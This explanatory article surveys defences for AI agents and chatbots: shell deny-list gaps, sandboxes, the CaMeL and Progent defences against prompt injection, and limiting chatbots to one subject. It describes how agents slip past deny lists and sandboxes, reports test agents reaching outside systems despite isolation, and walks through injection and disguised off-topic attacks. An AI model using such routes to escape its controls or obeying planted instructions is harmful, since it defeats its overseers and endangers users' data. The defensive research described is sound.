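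To measure a gap, Chen and Lin first had to define what a list is trying to stop. They define an operation by its effect on the file system, whatever command produces it. Write C(o) for all the commands on a machine that perform operation o, and B(L) for all the commands that list L blocks. In this simplified notation, their definitions are:

L blocks o if C(o) and B(L) share at least one command. It fully blocks o if B(L) contains every command in C(o), and incompletely blocks o if B(L) contains some of those commands but not all.

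They studied seven operations on files: showing the contents on screen, writing, creating, deleting, copying, changing access permissions and changing the owner. For each operation, they took all the lists that blocked at least one command performing it and calculated the share that left at least one other such command unblocked.

The study collected 1,709 lists from public projects on GitHub, containing 13,332 rules in total. The lists included a random sample of 1,000 for Claude Code, along with 136 for Codex and 573 for OpenCode.

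A tool called ShellSieve searched for the gaps. For each program on a standard Debian Linux system, it gave the program's manual to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which proposed ways the program might perform one of the seven operations. ShellSieve then ran each proposal in a sandbox and checked the effect. To test reading, for example, it put a marker text in a file and checked whether the marker appeared on the screen, and to test deletion, it checked whether the file was gone. When a proposal failed, the model received the error message and could try again, up to five times. ShellSieve tested the commands named in the deny lists the same way to determine which operations each list was meant to block. A program that could perform one of those operations without being blocked counted as a gap. The whole evaluation took three hours and cost $25 in model use.

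Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists that tried to block an operation left at least one gap, depending on the operation. For each of the three agents, the rate was above 46.2% for every operation. Projects with at least 1,000 stars (GitHub's measure of popularity) had the lowest rates for four of the seven operations, but their rates were still above 44.4%, and only 11 lists came from such projects.

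Professionally maintained lists still seem to have this problem. Claude Code's automatic mode has a built-in list of commands that can run arbitrary code, such as interpreters and shells, and sends them to the automated judge even if the user's own rules would allow them. Chen and Lin found that the list omitted a standard text-processing program that can start a shell and is present on practically every Unix-like system. They reported this to Anthropic, which was still reviewing it when they wrote.

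These figures are probably too low. ShellSieve ran every command it counted, so the gaps it found are real, but the language model probably missed some. The study also left out network operations such as sending data to another computer, which would have needed a more complicated test setup.

The meaning of the gaps is less certain, because Chen and Lin inferred each list's purpose from its contents. They argue that someone who writes a list will block at least one obvious command for any operation they care about, and will avoid blocking more than they need to. But a list's author who denies the usual delete command may only want to prevent a hasty mistake, not to make deletion impossible. The list can work well for that purpose despite its gaps, because the agent will usually choose the blocked command. Chen and Lin did not measure how often an agent doing ordinary work gets past its list.

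Chen and Lin tested three explanations for the gaps. The first was that the people writing the lists don't know about the commands they leave out. Using Debian's statistics on which programs people install, Chen and Lin found that less popular commands were more likely to be gaps. This pattern was clearest for reading, writing and creating files, and almost absent for deletion.

Another possibility is that list authors deliberately leave out commands with several uses, to keep them available for harmless work. The 35 commands that could perform more than one of the operations got past a median of 664 lists, against 281 for the 109 commands that could perform only one. Chen and Lin take this as confirmation. The evidence seems weaker than that, because a command that can perform several operations has more chances to get past a list, whatever its author intended.

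List authors more often missed commands whose short public summary mentions the operation than commands whose abilities are hidden behind an unrelated purpose. Among commands whose summary mentions the operation, 40.1% were gaps, compared with 5.7% of the rest. Part of that difference must arise because the rest include commands that can't perform the operation. Even so, the ordinary documentation for many of the missing commands describes what they do.

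Chen and Lin counted how many commands an author would have to add to close the gaps on their reference machine, but they did not test a remedy.

| Operation | Fewest to add | Average | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show contents | 200 | 217 | 222 |
| Write | 5 | 97 | 106 |
| Create | 63 | 98 | 180 |
| Delete | 38 | 54 | 58 |
| Copy | 27 | 39 | 40 |
| Change access permissions | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| Change owner | 7 | 11 | 12 |

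Blocking three more commands to stop an agent from changing access permissions is reasonable, but blocking 217 more to stop it from showing a file is not. The longer list would remove much of what makes a shell useful, and installing another program could open a new gap. For future work, Chen and Lin suggest combining the lists with a sandbox or an automated judge. They note that a judge examines the same command text as the rules, and that text written to mislead a language model may also mislead the judge.

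### Limiting effects instead of commands

Lecture slides from UT Austin divide the settings of coding agents into what the agent can touch and when it must ask for permission. Command lists mostly control when it must ask. A sandbox limits what the agent can touch, because the operating system blocks certain effects whatever command causes them. If the system forbids writing outside the project folder, any program that tries to write there fails, and the user doesn't have to know which programs could.

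Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and every process they start. It uses operating system features, Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. By default, a sandboxed command can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. Even there, it can't change Claude Code's own settings files, since a command that could edit them might grant itself more permissions. Network connections must go through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks the name of each destination against a list of allowed domains, which starts out empty.

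Reading is much less restricted. By default, sandboxed commands can read almost every file on the computer, including those that contain passwords and keys, unless the user lists those files for protection. File and network access therefore have to be restricted together. Anthropic warns that an agent with open network access could send the user's keys to an outside server, and one with unrestricted file access could tamper with the system to gain network access.

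Besides restricting access to files and the network, a sandbox can use the operating system to stop a process after a set number of minutes or cap its memory. These limits keep a runaway program from occupying the machine and restrict how much it can attempt in one run. Anthropic's description of the sandbox covers only files and the network, so a deployer who wants time or memory limits would normally add them separately.

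OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that Codex starts with network access off and a sandbox that typically confines it to the current workspace. In Claude Code, the sandbox is off by default and doesn't run on native Windows. If the sandbox is on but can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user has changed that setting. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may ask to run it again outside. An allow rule that matches the command also approves this retry, so a rule written to avoid a prompt can also let the command run outside the sandbox. Administrators can turn off these retries.

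Even with the sandbox on, Claude Code's tools for reading files and fetching web pages run outside it and follow the permission rules instead, so a sandbox with no network access doesn't by itself keep the agent off the web. According to a University of Vermont help page, users can't reverse a deny rule that an administrator has set, but they can widen what the sandbox lets commands read. Anthropic provides a setting that lets administrators stop users from widening that access.

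Sandboxes get in the way of legitimate work, which is the main reason people loosen them. Docker, which many developers use to run software in isolated packages, doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox. Most database clients can't connect from it, because they don't use the sandbox's network proxy. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", since each new capability needs configuring. The user can exempt a failing command from the sandbox, but it then runs with the user's full access. If the exempted program takes its instructions from a file in the project folder, the agent can edit that file to control what the program does outside the sandbox.

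Even with these exceptions, a sandbox has an advantage over a deny list because its strength doesn't depend on how many commands the author could think of. A skilled attacker who finds an unusual command gains nothing by it. The sandbox does depend on the operating system enforcing it without flaws and on the owner not opening too much. The second condition is hard to meet, and the model inside can use its full latent capability to find whatever the owner left open. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that agents under test had reached outside systems despite the intended isolation.

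### What a permitted address lets through

Users most readily make exceptions for network destinations, because an agent that can't download software libraries is of limited use. If a user allows GitHub, the agent can download the library it needs, but it can also download programs that strangers have put there and upload the user's files to any account that will accept them. Anthropic cites GitHub as an example of a broad domain that can let data out. The proxy decides by the destination's name and, by default, doesn't examine encrypted traffic, so it can't distinguish a download from a leak. Anthropic adds that code in the sandbox may be able to reach another host by disguising the connection as one to an allowed destination.

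The sandbox therefore limits which services the agent can contact but not what those services do for it, and some of them run programs. Goel describes an agent in a sealed container that is allowed to start a project's automated build and release process. That process runs on other machines, often with passwords for live systems and permission to publish software. In this example, neither the agent nor the build process is dangerous on its own, but the combination is. The same problem can arise when several restricted AI services work together.

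What the agent can do at a network destination depends largely on its credentials there. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code written by an agent can use whatever files, credentials and network access its surroundings offer, and advises allowing traffic only to approved addresses. Claude Code can also give a command a placeholder instead of a password, and the proxy then inserts the real password in requests to approved hosts. A hijacked agent then can't send the password elsewhere, but it can still do anything the password permits at the approved host. Goel recommends giving the agent only the permissions of the person it is working for, the same precaution that protected the supermarket's shopping lists.

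A deployer who knows the agent's jobs in advance can avoid much of this by replacing the shell with a few narrow tools and a policy engine that checks every call. But programmers seldom know in advance which programs they will need, so a coding agent without a shell would often be useless to them.

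## Assistants with narrow tools and a permission check outside the model

An email assistant needs tools to search a mailbox, read a message, send one, and perhaps add an event to a calendar, but it doesn't need a shell. Each tool does only one job and takes a few named arguments, such as a recipient and a text. Ordinary software can therefore check every call before it runs, for example by comparing the recipient with a list of addresses, without having to predict what a script would do.

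The argument that restricting tools limits what a system can do is strongest for these assistants. An agent affects the outside world only through its tool calls, as Shi, He and colleagues observe in *Progent* (2025). If the software approves only a few kinds of call, someone who fully controls the model's choices can still make only those calls.

The people most likely to push against this limit are outsiders rather than the assistant's users, because anyone can put text in front of the model by sending an email. Planting instructions in something an agent reads, as the attacker in Chen and Lin's study does, is called indirect prompt injection. Some newer models resist this well. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.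 Even 2% is a concern for an assistant that opens mail from strangers all day, and the post adds that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case. A check outside the model should hold even when the model has followed the attacker's instructions.

### Two acceptable tools and a leak

Suppose Nadia asks her email assistant to tell her colleague Tom when the surveyor is coming. The assistant has one tool for reading mail and another for sending it. Her mailbox contains a message in which a stranger tells the assistant to send him her latest bank statement.

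A tool allowlist can't stop an email assistant from sending a user's bank statement to a stranger, because the assistant needs to read and send mail to do its job. A useful permission has to depend on both what a message contains and who will receive it.

One way to write such a permission is to give every value v a set R(v) of people who may see it. If the assistant builds a text from several sources, only people who may see all of the sources may see the text:

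R(v) = R(s₁) ∩ R(s₂) ∩ … ∩ R(sₙ)

The software then approves a message only if the recipient is in R(text). For the bank statement, R contains Nadia and her bank, so the software refuses to send it to the stranger.

It also refuses to tell Tom the date. The date came from the surveyor's email, which Tom never received, so he isn't in the date's set either. The deployer has to decide how to handle such cases. The software could ask Nadia or treat some values as safe to release. A field that accepts only a date in the next year carries less than nine bits, so it can't leak much of a bank statement.

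Any such rule needs a record of where each piece of text came from. In an ordinary agent, one model reads all the input and writes all the output, so no software can tell which words in its reply came from which email.

### How CaMeL keeps track

Debenedetti and colleagues designed a system called CaMeL to provide that record, and described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It develops the programmer Simon Willison's proposal to use two models, one that can act and another that reads untrusted text. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues explain the design in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), whose co-author Ilia Shumailov also helped design CaMeL. CaMeL would handle Nadia's errand as follows.

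1. A planning model receives Nadia's request and the descriptions of the tools, but nothing from her mailbox. It writes a short Python program that finds the surveyor's latest message, extracts the date and sends the date to Tom.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the message and stores it as a variable. The planning model never sees the contents.
3. The interpreter hands the message to a second model, which has no tools, and asks it for the date.
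4. The interpreter records that the date came from the surveyor's message, along with who may read that message.
5. Before it sends anything, the interpreter applies a policy to the call, using the recipient, the text and the recorded origins of both.

The stranger's instructions can't add a step to this program, because the program existed before anything read the mail. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity. Untrusted text can still determine which of the program's existing branches runs. If the program writes to Tom when the visit is this week and to Priya when it is later, the surveyor's email determines which of them it writes to.

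Untrusted text can also corrupt a value. If somebody forges an email from the surveyor, Tom gets the wrong date. When a program asks the second model to summarise the whole mailbox, planted text could influence the summary, and an attacker might get private details into a message Nadia did want to send. The policy in the last step covers this case, but the fixed program doesn't.

The separation requires the planning model to write code that handles a tool's output before any output exists, so somebody must document the exact format each tool returns. Peters-Gill and colleagues consider this a modest job that a deployer does once for each set of tools. Using two models also slows the assistant. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, a critique from a security company, estimate that an errand in which the second model reads ten emails could take more than ten seconds.

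### Progent's rules

Progent leaves the agent unchanged and puts a check between the agent and its tools. A Progent policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids one tool and sets conditions on its arguments. For Nadia's errand, one rule might allow searches for mail from the surveyor, and another might allow messages to addresses at Nadia's firm. Progent applies the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that matches no rule. When it blocks a call, by default it sends the agent a message explaining the refusal, so that the agent can try something else.

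A deployer can write lasting rules that apply to every task and rank them so that a company's rules override a user's. Writing rules by hand for each task would take longer than doing the task, so Progent has a language model write the task-specific rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have tampered with.

Sometimes the rules have to change during the work. After each tool call, a model decides whether the policy might need an update, without seeing what the tool returned. If it might, the model then reads the result and proposes a new policy. At this point planted text could influence the proposal, so a separate program compares the old policy with the new one. Write A(P) for the set of all calls that policy P allows. The new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

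A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The check uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver looks for a call that P′ allows and P doesn't. If there is none, the update hasn't expanded the agent's permissions.

In Nadia's case, the agent might look up Tom's address, and the model might then propose allowing messages to that address alone. The solver finds that this permits nothing new, and the change takes effect. If the stranger's email leads the model to propose adding his address, the solver finds that the change would newly permit messages to the stranger, and the proposal goes to an approver. The approver is either a person or a fixed instruction to accept or refuse, depending on the settings. The agent's permissions therefore cannot grow unless the approver agrees. Software can compare the rules reliably because they are written in a very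 narrow language, unlike shell commands.

Progent's rules don't record where an argument's value came from. If Nadia asks the assistant to answer a client, the policy has to allow a message to that client. Planted text in the client's email could then lead the model to include information from another conversation in the reply, and the rules would still allow the call. Shi and colleagues say that Progent can't prevent attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. In CaMeL, the model drafting the reply would see only the texts that the program gave it, and a policy could check where those texts came from.

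### Tasks completed and attacks stopped

Both systems were tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti helped develop. It has 97 ordinary tasks in office work, Slack messaging, banking and travel, and 35 goals an attacker might have, such as diverting a payment. Testers count how many tasks an agent completes and how many planted instructions it carries out.

With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and Shi and colleagues report that the agent remained about as useful as before. In that test, the approver accepted every expansion of the policy, to imitate a careless user. The first policy alone, without updates, reduced the rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. In all of these tests the policy allowed read-only tools by default, so most of the protection came from rules about actions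 such as sending and paying.

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo in which several agents share the work. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. For GPT-4.1, the rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%. The remaining successes all occurred where one agent passed text to another. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, though Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might have worked. They ran CaMeL with no policies on data, so these figures measure the effect of the fixed program alone.

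A fixed set of attacks can make a defence look better than it is, because real attackers try again. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite the planted text, using only the number of successes as feedback. The rewriting greatly weakened defences that look for suspicious wording. One such detector stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini but let 28.0% of the rewritten ones succeed. Attack success rates against CaMeL changed by no more than 0.3 percentage points. The table gives the results with rewritten attacks on the 57 tasks in banking, Slack and travel.

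| Model | Tasks done, unprotected | With Progent | With CaMeL | Successful attacks, unprotected | With Progent | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 63.2% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 7.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 73.7% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 57.9% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 78.9% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 4.6% | 0.5% |
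| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 63.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

On average, Progent lowered task completion by about 6 points and CaMeL by about 36. One task is 1.8 points, so the smaller of Progent's losses amount to two or three tasks and may be partly chance. CaMeL's losses are far too large to be explained by chance. Whether its protection justifies them depends on the model. CaMeL removed a serious risk for GPT-4o-mini, but for Claude Haiku 4.5 it lowered task completion by almost 30 points to prevent an attack rate of 1.8%.

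Ma and colleagues excluded AgentDojo's office tasks, which include email, from these figures because the agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in more than half of the trial cases. They also treat their rates for Progent as a lower bound because they developed the attacks against a different policy-writing model from the one in the final test.

Neither system's results carry over to an agent with a shell. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted both ideas to shell commands and tested them on five models. Neither adaptation produced a statistically significant reduction in successful attacks. *INFUSE* limits this conclusion to its own adaptations, but the result is consistent with the argument for narrow tools, which assumes that the agent has no universal tool such as a shell.

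### Errands that nobody can plan in advance

Now suppose Nadia asks the assistant to do everything on the to-do list that Alice emailed her. Her request doesn't mention any of the actions. CaMeL's planning model has to write the whole program before anything reads the list, and Progent's first policy can allow little more than finding the email.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan partway through. They built a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require it, with an average of seven steps and 33 available tools. In these tasks, the agent is often right to follow instructions from outside. For example, a shop's checkout page may tell the customer to log in first.

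Without protection, GPT-4o completed 53.3% of the tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro 51.7%, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 60.0%. With Progent, they completed 6.7%, 25.0% and 13.3% respectively, and with CaMeL they completed none. Attacks on the CaMeL agents never succeeded, but this is weak evidence of security because the agents completed no tasks. Li and colleagues found that the model that writes Progent's policies made small mistakes about which tools to permit, and that these built up over a long task until the policy blocked nearly every useful tool.

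The benchmark is deliberately hard on both systems. Three of its authors had also designed a rival defence, DRIFT, which kept more of the agents' usefulness in the same test (30.0% to 36.7% with these models). CaMeL also needs policies written for each set of tools, and Ma and colleagues left it out of their run on AgentDyn for that reason. Still, the main problem follows from CaMeL's design, because a program that nobody can change after reading the mail can't include steps that can be known only from the mail.

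Peters-Gill and colleagues reply that CaMeL tends to reduce performance less as models improve. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL lowered completion by an average of 21.6 points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The AutoDojo results fit this less well, because DeepSeek-v4-Flash did best of the five models without protection and lost the most with CaMeL. Better planning also can't supply information that the planner isn't allowed to see.

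Progent lets permissions expand with approval, which makes some open-ended errands possible but also gives attackers a request they can try to get approved. With DeepSeek-v4-Flash as the agent and every expansion accepted, 5 of 24 attacks succeeded on tasks where the user had left the choice of action to outside content. The numbers are small, but the rate of about 21% is well above the model's 4.6% across all tasks. Nadia could avoid the problem by reading Alice's list herself and giving the assistant one item at a time, but she would then be doing part of the work she wanted to delegate.

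### What a working check still lets through

The check can work correctly while the assistant gives Nadia a wrong answer. If she asks which of two builders' quotes is cheaper, text planted in one of them may lead the model to name the wrong builder, and she may then hire that builder. The assistant makes no forbidden call, because it has only read her mail and replied to her. Tallam and Miller describe a similar route, in which a summary repeats a planted instruction and the human reader carries it out. They propose adding a program that inspects the assistant's replies for suspicious links and commands. Shi and colleagues accept that Progent does not stop attacks on the assistant's text output, and recommend using it alongside defences inside the model.

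Small amounts of information can also leak through permitted calls. If a program contacts a website once for every unread email, the site's owner learns how many unread emails Nadia has. Tallam and Miller point out that timing and error messages can also leak information, and suggest limiting the number of repetitions whenever that number depends on private data.

Someone also has to write good policies. Tallam and Miller warn that CaMeL needs a policy for every tool, so a company with hundreds of internal services may end up with inconsistent and duplicated rules. They recommend keeping the rules in one shared, testable language. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes a similar objection to Progent's handwritten rules, and adds that planted text may cause an update to loosen them. The solver addresses the second problem by detecting every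 update that would loosen the rules, but this doesn't help if the approver accepts everything. Progent can also run as a separate server that needs no changes to the agent, but then it can't check the agent's built-in tools.

The protection therefore depends in part on how carefully someone approves expansions of the assistant's permissions. Shi and colleagues found that only 6% of policy updates in their AgentDojo tests needed approval, which is far less work than approving every command. But any attacker's attempt to widen the permissions will be among the updates that need approval. Their reviewer stopped every attack, but did so in an experiment about attacks. Anthropic's paid testers, who saw planted commands as routine requests, missed most of them. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a user who approves the wrong expansion can defeat the guarantee.

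Tallam and Miller propose asking for approval less often but making it stricter for riskier actions. The assistant could list calendar events after a basic check on where the data came from. Moving a file to a shared folder would need a quick confirmation if any of the information came from an untrusted source. Sending an email outside the company or transferring money would need the full check and multi-factor authentication by the user.

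## Company chatbots held to one subject

Checking tool calls does little to restrict a chatbot that mostly writes text. Suppose a bank puts an assistant on its website to answer questions about accounts, cards and loans. Software can check the few tool calls it makes, such as the one that blocks a lost card. But the bank also doesn't want the assistant to write poems or do homework, which it can do without tools. So the bank needs a way to judge what each message is about. Developers use the term "scoping" for making a model answer requests within one subject and reject all others.

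Companies have struggled publicly to keep their chatbots on one subject. Fortune (2024) reported that in January 2024, the parcel company DPD's chatbot failed to connect a London musician with a human, so he asked it for a joke and then for a poem. It wrote a poem about a useless chatbot named DPD. The Information reported that a user got the chatbot on Gap's shopping site to answer questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany, and that Sierra, the startup whose software ran the chatbot, apologised to Gap.

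In March 2026, developers noticed that Pepper, the ordering assistant of the restaurant chain Chipotle, would write Python code. According to Gizmodo, one of them then let other programs use Pepper as a general model and called it "free inference via fast food" (inference means running a model). CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) reports that Chipotle has since fixed the problem.

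These stories show how much of a general model's ability users can still reach through a chatbot meant for one subject. We can't use them to estimate how often chatbots stray, because people post the funniest failures.

### One message through a guardrail framework

The chip company NVIDIA publishes NeMo Guardrails, a free framework for building guardrails. Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues explain in *NeMo Guardrails* (2023) that developers write example messages for each intent (what the customer wants, such as reporting a lost bank card) and flows that set out what the assistant should do next.

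Suppose a customer writes: "I left my card on the bus. Can you block it, and how long does a new one take?"

1. The input check comes first. In the 2023 design, a model reads the message and gives a yes or no answer to whether it would make the assistant break its rules. The check can reject the message or change it, for instance by masking a card number.
2. The software then looks for the intent. It finds the five example messages most similar to the customer's, puts them in a prompt and asks the model to name what the customer wants.
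3. If the bank has written a flow for lost cards, the software follows it. According to NVIDIA's *Colang Architecture Guide*, the model chooses the next step if no flow applies, after seeing the five most similar flows.
4. To find the delivery time, the software searches the bank's help pages. A retrieval check can drop or edit a passage before the model sees it.
5. To block the card, the flow calls a tool. Checks at this stage control which tools can run and examine their inputs and outputs, as NVIDIA's *Guardrails Sequence Diagrams* explains.
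6. If the bank has written a fixed reply, the software uses it, and otherwise the model writes one. The output check can then block or edit the reply.

| Step | What fixed software does | What a model may judge |
|---|---|---|
| Input check | Stops the message after a bad verdict | Whether the message is an attack or off-topic |
| Intent | Finds similar examples | What the customer wants |
| Flow | Follows the bank's script, if there is one | What to do next, if there is none |
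| Retrieval check | Searches the help pages | Whether a passage is suitable |
| Tool check | Compares the call with the bank's rules | Whether to call a tool at all, if no script applies |
| Output check | Sends a fixed reply, if there is one | What to write otherwise, and whether it is acceptable |

Even the search for similar messages uses a neural network, which turns each message into a list of numbers so that messages with similar meanings get similar lists. A deployer can skip the model in the second step and use the closest example's intent, according to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process*, but the system still judges a message's subject by learned similarity.

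Older chatbots had a closed list of intents and a closed list of replies, which gave the designers tight control but made the chatbots rigid and laborious to build. In NeMo Guardrails, the model writes the name of the intent itself, so it can produce one that the bank never defined. Rebedea and colleagues present this as an advantage, because a model given a travel company's flow for booking bus tickets should be able to work out a similar one for flights. But the model can also produce a new intent for a customer who wants a poem. Unless the bank has written a flow that catches unexpected requests, or a separate check on the subject, the model decides what to do with them, so the system works more like a deny list than an allow list.

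The 2023 output check tests whether a reply is legal, ethical and harmless, so a poem about a bank would usually pass. A bank that wants to block the poem has to word the check to cover the reply's subject as well. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists topic control among the common uses of input checks.

Rebedea and colleagues tested the intents and flows on 231 banking questions covering 77 intents, and reported good results even with models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. Each intent needed at least three examples. Because every question was about banking, the test showed that the framework can recognise what a bank's customer wants, but gave little evidence about whether it refuses off-topic requests, such as one for a poem. They also tested the input and output checks on an equal mix of harmful and helpful requests. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo blocked 93% of the harmful requests on its own and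 close to 99% with both checks. The checks also blocked 2% of the helpful requests. Each answer took about three times as long and cost about three times as much, because the framework called the model separately for the intent, the next step and the reply. NVIDIA has since added a setting that combines the three calls into one.

### Training a model to refuse other subjects

A bank can also change the model. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) compared six ways of making a model do some tasks and refuse everything else. They did the work at IBM and published it at the AAAI conference in 2026. They tested three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, one each from Mistral, IBM and Meta, on tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive, summarising news, writing story endings and working out what a described function returns.

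The simplest method was a system prompt that named the permitted tasks and told the model to answer anything else with "I cannot answer that." All the other methods added something to this prompt.

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on correct answers to permitted requests and on the fixed refusal for forbidden ones.
- Preference learning gives the model both an answer and a refusal for each request, and trains it to favour the right one. Yunis and colleagues used a common version called Direct Preference Optimization.
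- A probe leaves the model unchanged. It is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers the network computes while processing a request, and decides whether to accept the request.
- Circuit Breakers, a method that other researchers had developed against dangerous requests, changes those activations so that the model can no longer produce a sensible answer to a forbidden request.
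- The sixth method was fine-tuning followed by Circuit Breakers.

Circuit Breakers training has two goals. Write r(x) for the original model's activations on request x, and r′(x) for the activations after training. The training tries to make both of these small:

‖r(x) − r′(x)‖² for permitted requests, and max(0, cos(r(x), r′(x))) for forbidden ones

The first expression is zero if training has left the activations unchanged. The cosine in the second is 1 when the old and new activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so training pushes the activations for forbidden requests away from their original direction. The model then tends to answer those requests with broken text instead of a refusal. When Yunis and colleagues asked for a letter to a younger self, the reply kept repeating "words" and "TV". A bank would need extra software to catch such replies and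 send a polite message instead.

Every trained method refused at least 95% of forbidden requests of the kinds seen in training, whereas the prompt alone refused 70% in one test and 33% in another. The refusal rate for kinds of request missing from the training examples is more important, because customers can ask for anything. The table gives results for the Mistral model in two tests, one permitting classification and writing tasks, the other mathematics and program tasks.

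| Method | Classification and writing: permitted requests refused | Classification and writing: unfamiliar requests refused | Mathematics and programs: permitted requests refused | Mathematics and programs: unfamiliar requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 10% | 42% | 16% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 28% | 0% | 52% |
| Preference learning | 1% | 54% | 1% | 78% |
| Probe | 19% | 91% | 4% | 93% |
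| Circuit Breakers | 10% | 79% | 16% | 96% |
| Fine-tuning, then Circuit Breakers | 7% | 54% | 26% | 64% |

Results varied widely between tasks, so small gaps between these averages mean little. The methods that refused the largest share of unfamiliar requests also tended to refuse permitted ones. In the first test, fine-tuning did worse than the prompt alone on unfamiliar requests. The forbidden examples used for fine-tuning in that test came from only two kinds of task, mathematics and programs, and the model seems to have learned to refuse only those two.

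Other experiments support this explanation. When Yunis and colleagues drew the same number of training examples from more kinds of forbidden request, fine-tuning improved a lot and became the best method. Circuit Breakers did better when the examples covered few kinds, but its results depended heavily on details such as training length. Most methods worked with as few as 128 examples. A bank building such a model should therefore collect many kinds of irrelevant request but doesn't need many of each. Yunis and colleagues recommend starting with fine-tuning and a probe unless varied examples are hard to get.

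Yunis and colleagues also tested the Mistral model against attempts to get around the restriction, ranging from misleading instructions inside the request to a second model that rewrites the request until it works. The prompt and fine-tuning resisted these attacks poorly, and preference learning also failed often. Circuit Breakers, with or without fine-tuning, resisted better. The probe resisted well but often refused permitted requests. They conclude that none of the methods is "even close to perfect". The count of successful attacks probably overstates what an attacker would gain, because one kind of attack appeared to get past every method but mostly produced generic or invalid replies.

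The paper's explanation for the difference is that fine-tuning and preference learning changed the activations mainly at the end of a request, while Circuit Breakers changed them throughout, which may leave an attacker fewer gaps. All of these methods except the prompt and the probe add a small set of new weights to the original ones. Anyone who has the model itself can remove the new weights and recover its full capability, but the bank's customers can't.

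### Off-topic questions that look like bank business

Many companies can't train the model they rent, so they rely on a system prompt to keep it on one subject. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works. It defines operational safety as a model's ability to accept or refuse requests appropriately when it has a specific purpose. The researchers created 21 assistants, including BankHelper, from prompts that set out each assistant's role, what it may and may not do, and a standard reply to irrelevant questions.

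In English, each assistant received 50 questions within its subject and 3,351 exam questions on unrelated subjects such as astronomy and law. Lei and colleagues then had a language model rewrite the exam questions to look like the assistant's own business while still asking for the same answer. A fractions problem, for example, might reappear as a question about an accounting entry. They repeated the tests in Chinese and Hindi. The overall score combines A, the share of legitimate questions accepted, with R, the average of the refusal rates for plain and disguised off-topic questions:

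score = 2AR / (A + R)

The largest Qwen-3 model accepted 99.05% of legitimate questions. It refused 99.32% of plain off-topic questions and 28.70% of disguised ones, so R is 64.01% and the score is 77.77%. The study covered 20 open-weight models from six families. The table shows the largest from each family and, for comparison, three commercial models from 2025.

| Model | Legitimate questions accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Disguised off-topic refused | Score |
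|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.9% |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 73.7% | 94.2% | 18.2% | 63.8% |
| Phi-4 (15B) | 95.1% | 83.7% | 27.8% | 70.3% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% | 73.3% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 77.8% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.1% |
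| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.5% |

The best commercial models did far better than the open ones, and companies have released stronger models since. Lei and colleagues consider a high score necessary but not sufficient, even for the best models. With a further disguise, they got flagship models to answer a coding question that the prompt forbade. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a cheap model of the kind a company might choose for customer service, refused only 7.9% of plain off-topic questions.

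The prompt's content strongly affected how often Llama-3.3 refused plain off-topic questions. Lei and colleagues found that it refused 18% when given only the opening paragraph of each prompt, 85% with six of the eight paragraphs, and 71% with all eight. It never refused more than 5% of disguised questions.

A model that failed once was also more likely to fail again in the same conversation. Lei and colleagues tested a human-resources assistant by starting with a disguised question that the model had already answered, then asking others. Llama-3.3's refusal rate for disguised questions fell from 68.9% to 2.8%, and Mistral's from 92.9% to 29.2%. A check that sees only the latest message wouldn't be affected by the earlier answers, but it also couldn't recognise a request that a customer spreads over several messages.

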